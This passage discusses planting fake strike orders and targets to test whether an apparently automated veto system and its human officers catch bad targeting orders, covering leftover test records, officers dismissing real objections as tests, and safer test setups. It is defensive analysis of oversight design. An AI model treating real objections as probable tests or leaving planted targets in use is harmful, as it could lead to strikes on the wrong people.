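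A planted target could also remain in the records after the test. Somebody may copy it into another database, where an analyst could find it months later and mistake it for an old but genuine record of an enemy headquarters. The people running the tests would have to trace and delete every copy, which would be hard in an organisation that failed to connect an analyst's note about Minab with the main target record.

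Tests could also undermine the veto. With 10 planted orders and about 4.5 real bad ones flagged in every 1,000, more than two thirds of the correct objections would be tests. A busy officer who suspects another test may dismiss an objection to a real order. He should have to treat every objection as real until the system reveals the test, which it should do at once. No one should plant an order while troops are waiting for air support, because they may not be able to wait while he deals with it.

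It is safer to plant test cases at the planning stage, days before anyone assigns a weapon, or on a separate console that looks the same but isn't connected to the strike network. Officers may behave more carefully on a console they know is harmless, so the results would probably be too favourable, but that is better than a test that kills someone.
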